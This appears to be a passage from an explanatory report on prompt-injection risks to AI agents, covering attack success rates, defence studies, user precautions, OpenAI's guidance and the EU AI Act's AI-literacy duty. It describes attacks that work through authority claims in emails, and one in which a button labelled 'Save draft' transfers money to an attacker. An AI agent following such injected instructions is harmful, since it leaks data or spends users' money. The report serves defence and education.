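| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | 0.56% / 0.18% | 13 of 40 / 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface (200 attempts) | 0.54% / 0.25% | 1 of 14 / 1 of 14 |
| Browsing (10 attempts) | 3.70% / 0% | 11 of 129 / 0 of 129 |

A persistent attacker can succeed in many scenarios even when few attempts work. With safeguards in place, fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded in the coding test, but the attacker got through at least once in a tenth of the scenarios. No attempt succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios with safeguards, but if those were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

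Anthropic ran these tests on its own products. In the coding test, the attacker had also practised on earlier models instead of Opus 5, which probably made the results look better.

Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement may work better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only program code that checked responses before delivering them succeeded, allowing no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But these attacks were attempts to extract secrets, which a program can search for if it knows what they are. It is much harder to write code that recognises a biased summary or an unsuitable job candidate.

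Combining defences also helps. After the text the model had retrieved, Shi and colleagues added a warning not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, which had the warning but no training against these attacks.

A user who checks the agent's work adds another layer of defence, but the benefit may be smaller than the one calculated from the formula. The formula uses the same d for every attack, but the injections that get past the model and its safeguards may be the most plausible ones, which users are also likely to miss.

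### Precautions that do not depend on noticing

Users can also limit the damage an attack does. If each successful attack costs L, the expected loss from n injections is nq(1 − d)L. In the earlier case, with 20 injections and q at 5%, if a compromised assistant could spend $1,000 of the user's money each time, the expected loss would be up to $1,000(1 − d).

| Precaution | Expected loss |
|---|---|
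| One-time notice (d = 8.6%) | $914 |
| Interrupting alert (d = 25%) | $750 |
| One-time notice, and a limit of $50 per attack | $46 |

The spending limit caps financial losses even if the user never notices an attack. It doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks or limit losses that don't involve money, such as leaked medical records.

In November 2025, OpenAI advised users to give an agent access only to the sensitive data and accounts it needs for the task. For example, someone using OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to research a holiday can choose a mode in which the agent isn't logged in to any websites. If half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed need a logged-in account, using this mode reduces the risk as much as halving q would.

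Organisations can make such decisions for all their staff. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think* advises newsrooms to isolate what AI tools can access and adopt a policy on what staff may connect to them. It notes that this can be complicated because many existing services now include AI features.

OpenAI also recommends giving agents specific instructions instead of broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) helps explain why. It compares pairs of emails that differ only in one clause, in which the sender claims an authority the user has not granted. Whether the agent should reply depends on what the user has allowed it to do, which a detector cannot determine from the email alone. On these emails, the detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59,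 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A narrow task makes it clearer which actions are unauthorised, but it doesn't prevent them. In the same study, a model trained to resist injections became more likely to send emails when the user had authorised it only to read. Removing the agent's permission to send email is safer than telling it not to, because a manipulated model may ignore the instruction but can't send email without permission. The user then has to send legitimate replies.

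Confirming consequential actions relies more on the user's judgement. OpenAI's agents pause before steps such as a purchase, and OpenAI advises users to check that the action and any shared information are appropriate. This is easier than noticing an attack unprompted, because the user has a specific decision to make while refusing still prevents the harm. But a confirmation helps only if it describes the real action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) considers confirmations that copy the label on a web page's button. In one test scenario, a button marked "Save draft" transfers money to the attacker's accomplice, so even a user who read the label carefully would approve the transfer. The paper proposes basing the description on the action the browser is about to carry out.

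OpenAI also advises users to watch the agent while it works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's. This requires sustained attention. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people overseeing agents often did not notice lapses in their own oversight.

Reporting a suspected attack may come too late for the person who noticed it but can protect others. An injection on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, so many users may be able to spot the same attack. If it succeeds against 100 users and each has a 2.7% chance of correctly identifying it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. This assumes that users notice independently, which would not hold if the attack left no trace for any of them. A user who identifies the attack also has to report it, and someone has to distinguish that report from the false alarms. OpenAI's list of steps for users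 doesn't include reporting, although the company pays security researchers who find such attacks.

OpenAI's 2026 article puts more of the responsibility on the system. It argues that filters usually miss well-developed injections because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore recommends that developers limit what a manipulated agent can do. The article compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company limits the refunds and flags suspicious messages.

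In this approach, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent, such as an email, and an action that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT is about to send out information from a conversation, a safeguard called Safe Url either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The article gives no figures for how often Safe Url stops an attack or how often users approve a request they should refuse.

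The two documents suggest a sensible way to divide the work between software and users. Software can inspect every document, including text the user can't see, and enforce limits consistently. Users know what they want the agent to do and which data it needs. Their knowledge is probably most useful when they decide what to allow before a task begins and when they confirm a few important actions. If they have to confirm every minor step, they may start approving requests without reading them.

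### What EU law requires employers to teach

The EU's AI Act makes some user education a legal duty. Article 4 applies to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. It originally required both to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

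Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI systems on their behalf. These measures must take into account the users' knowledge and experience, the context in which the system will be used and the people it will affect. But the article explicitly does not require providers and deployers to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls this a "binding obligation of means", which requires an effort but not a particular result.

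The European Commission had proposed replacing the duty with a requirement for the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty for companies, and the final wording closely follows Parliament's version.

Article 4 does not specify any measured outcome, such as fewer accepted errors, a higher detection rate or fewer successful attacks. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the law requires neither standard training nor a certificate. It recommends that organisations record the content, length and participants of their training and regularly evaluate whether it has met its objectives, which they choose themselves. An employer could therefore have good records of a course without knowing whether it made staff better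 at checking an AI's work.

More specific guidance may follow. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. It also requires the European AI Board, which represents the member states, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The examples and recommendations could encourage employers to test what staff do after training, but the article doesn't require them to include this.

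The duty does not cover people who use AI for private purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of a deployer still excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone whose AI assistant reads their private email and can access their bank account has no employer with a duty to train them, so they depend on the product's safeguards and whatever advice its developer publishes.
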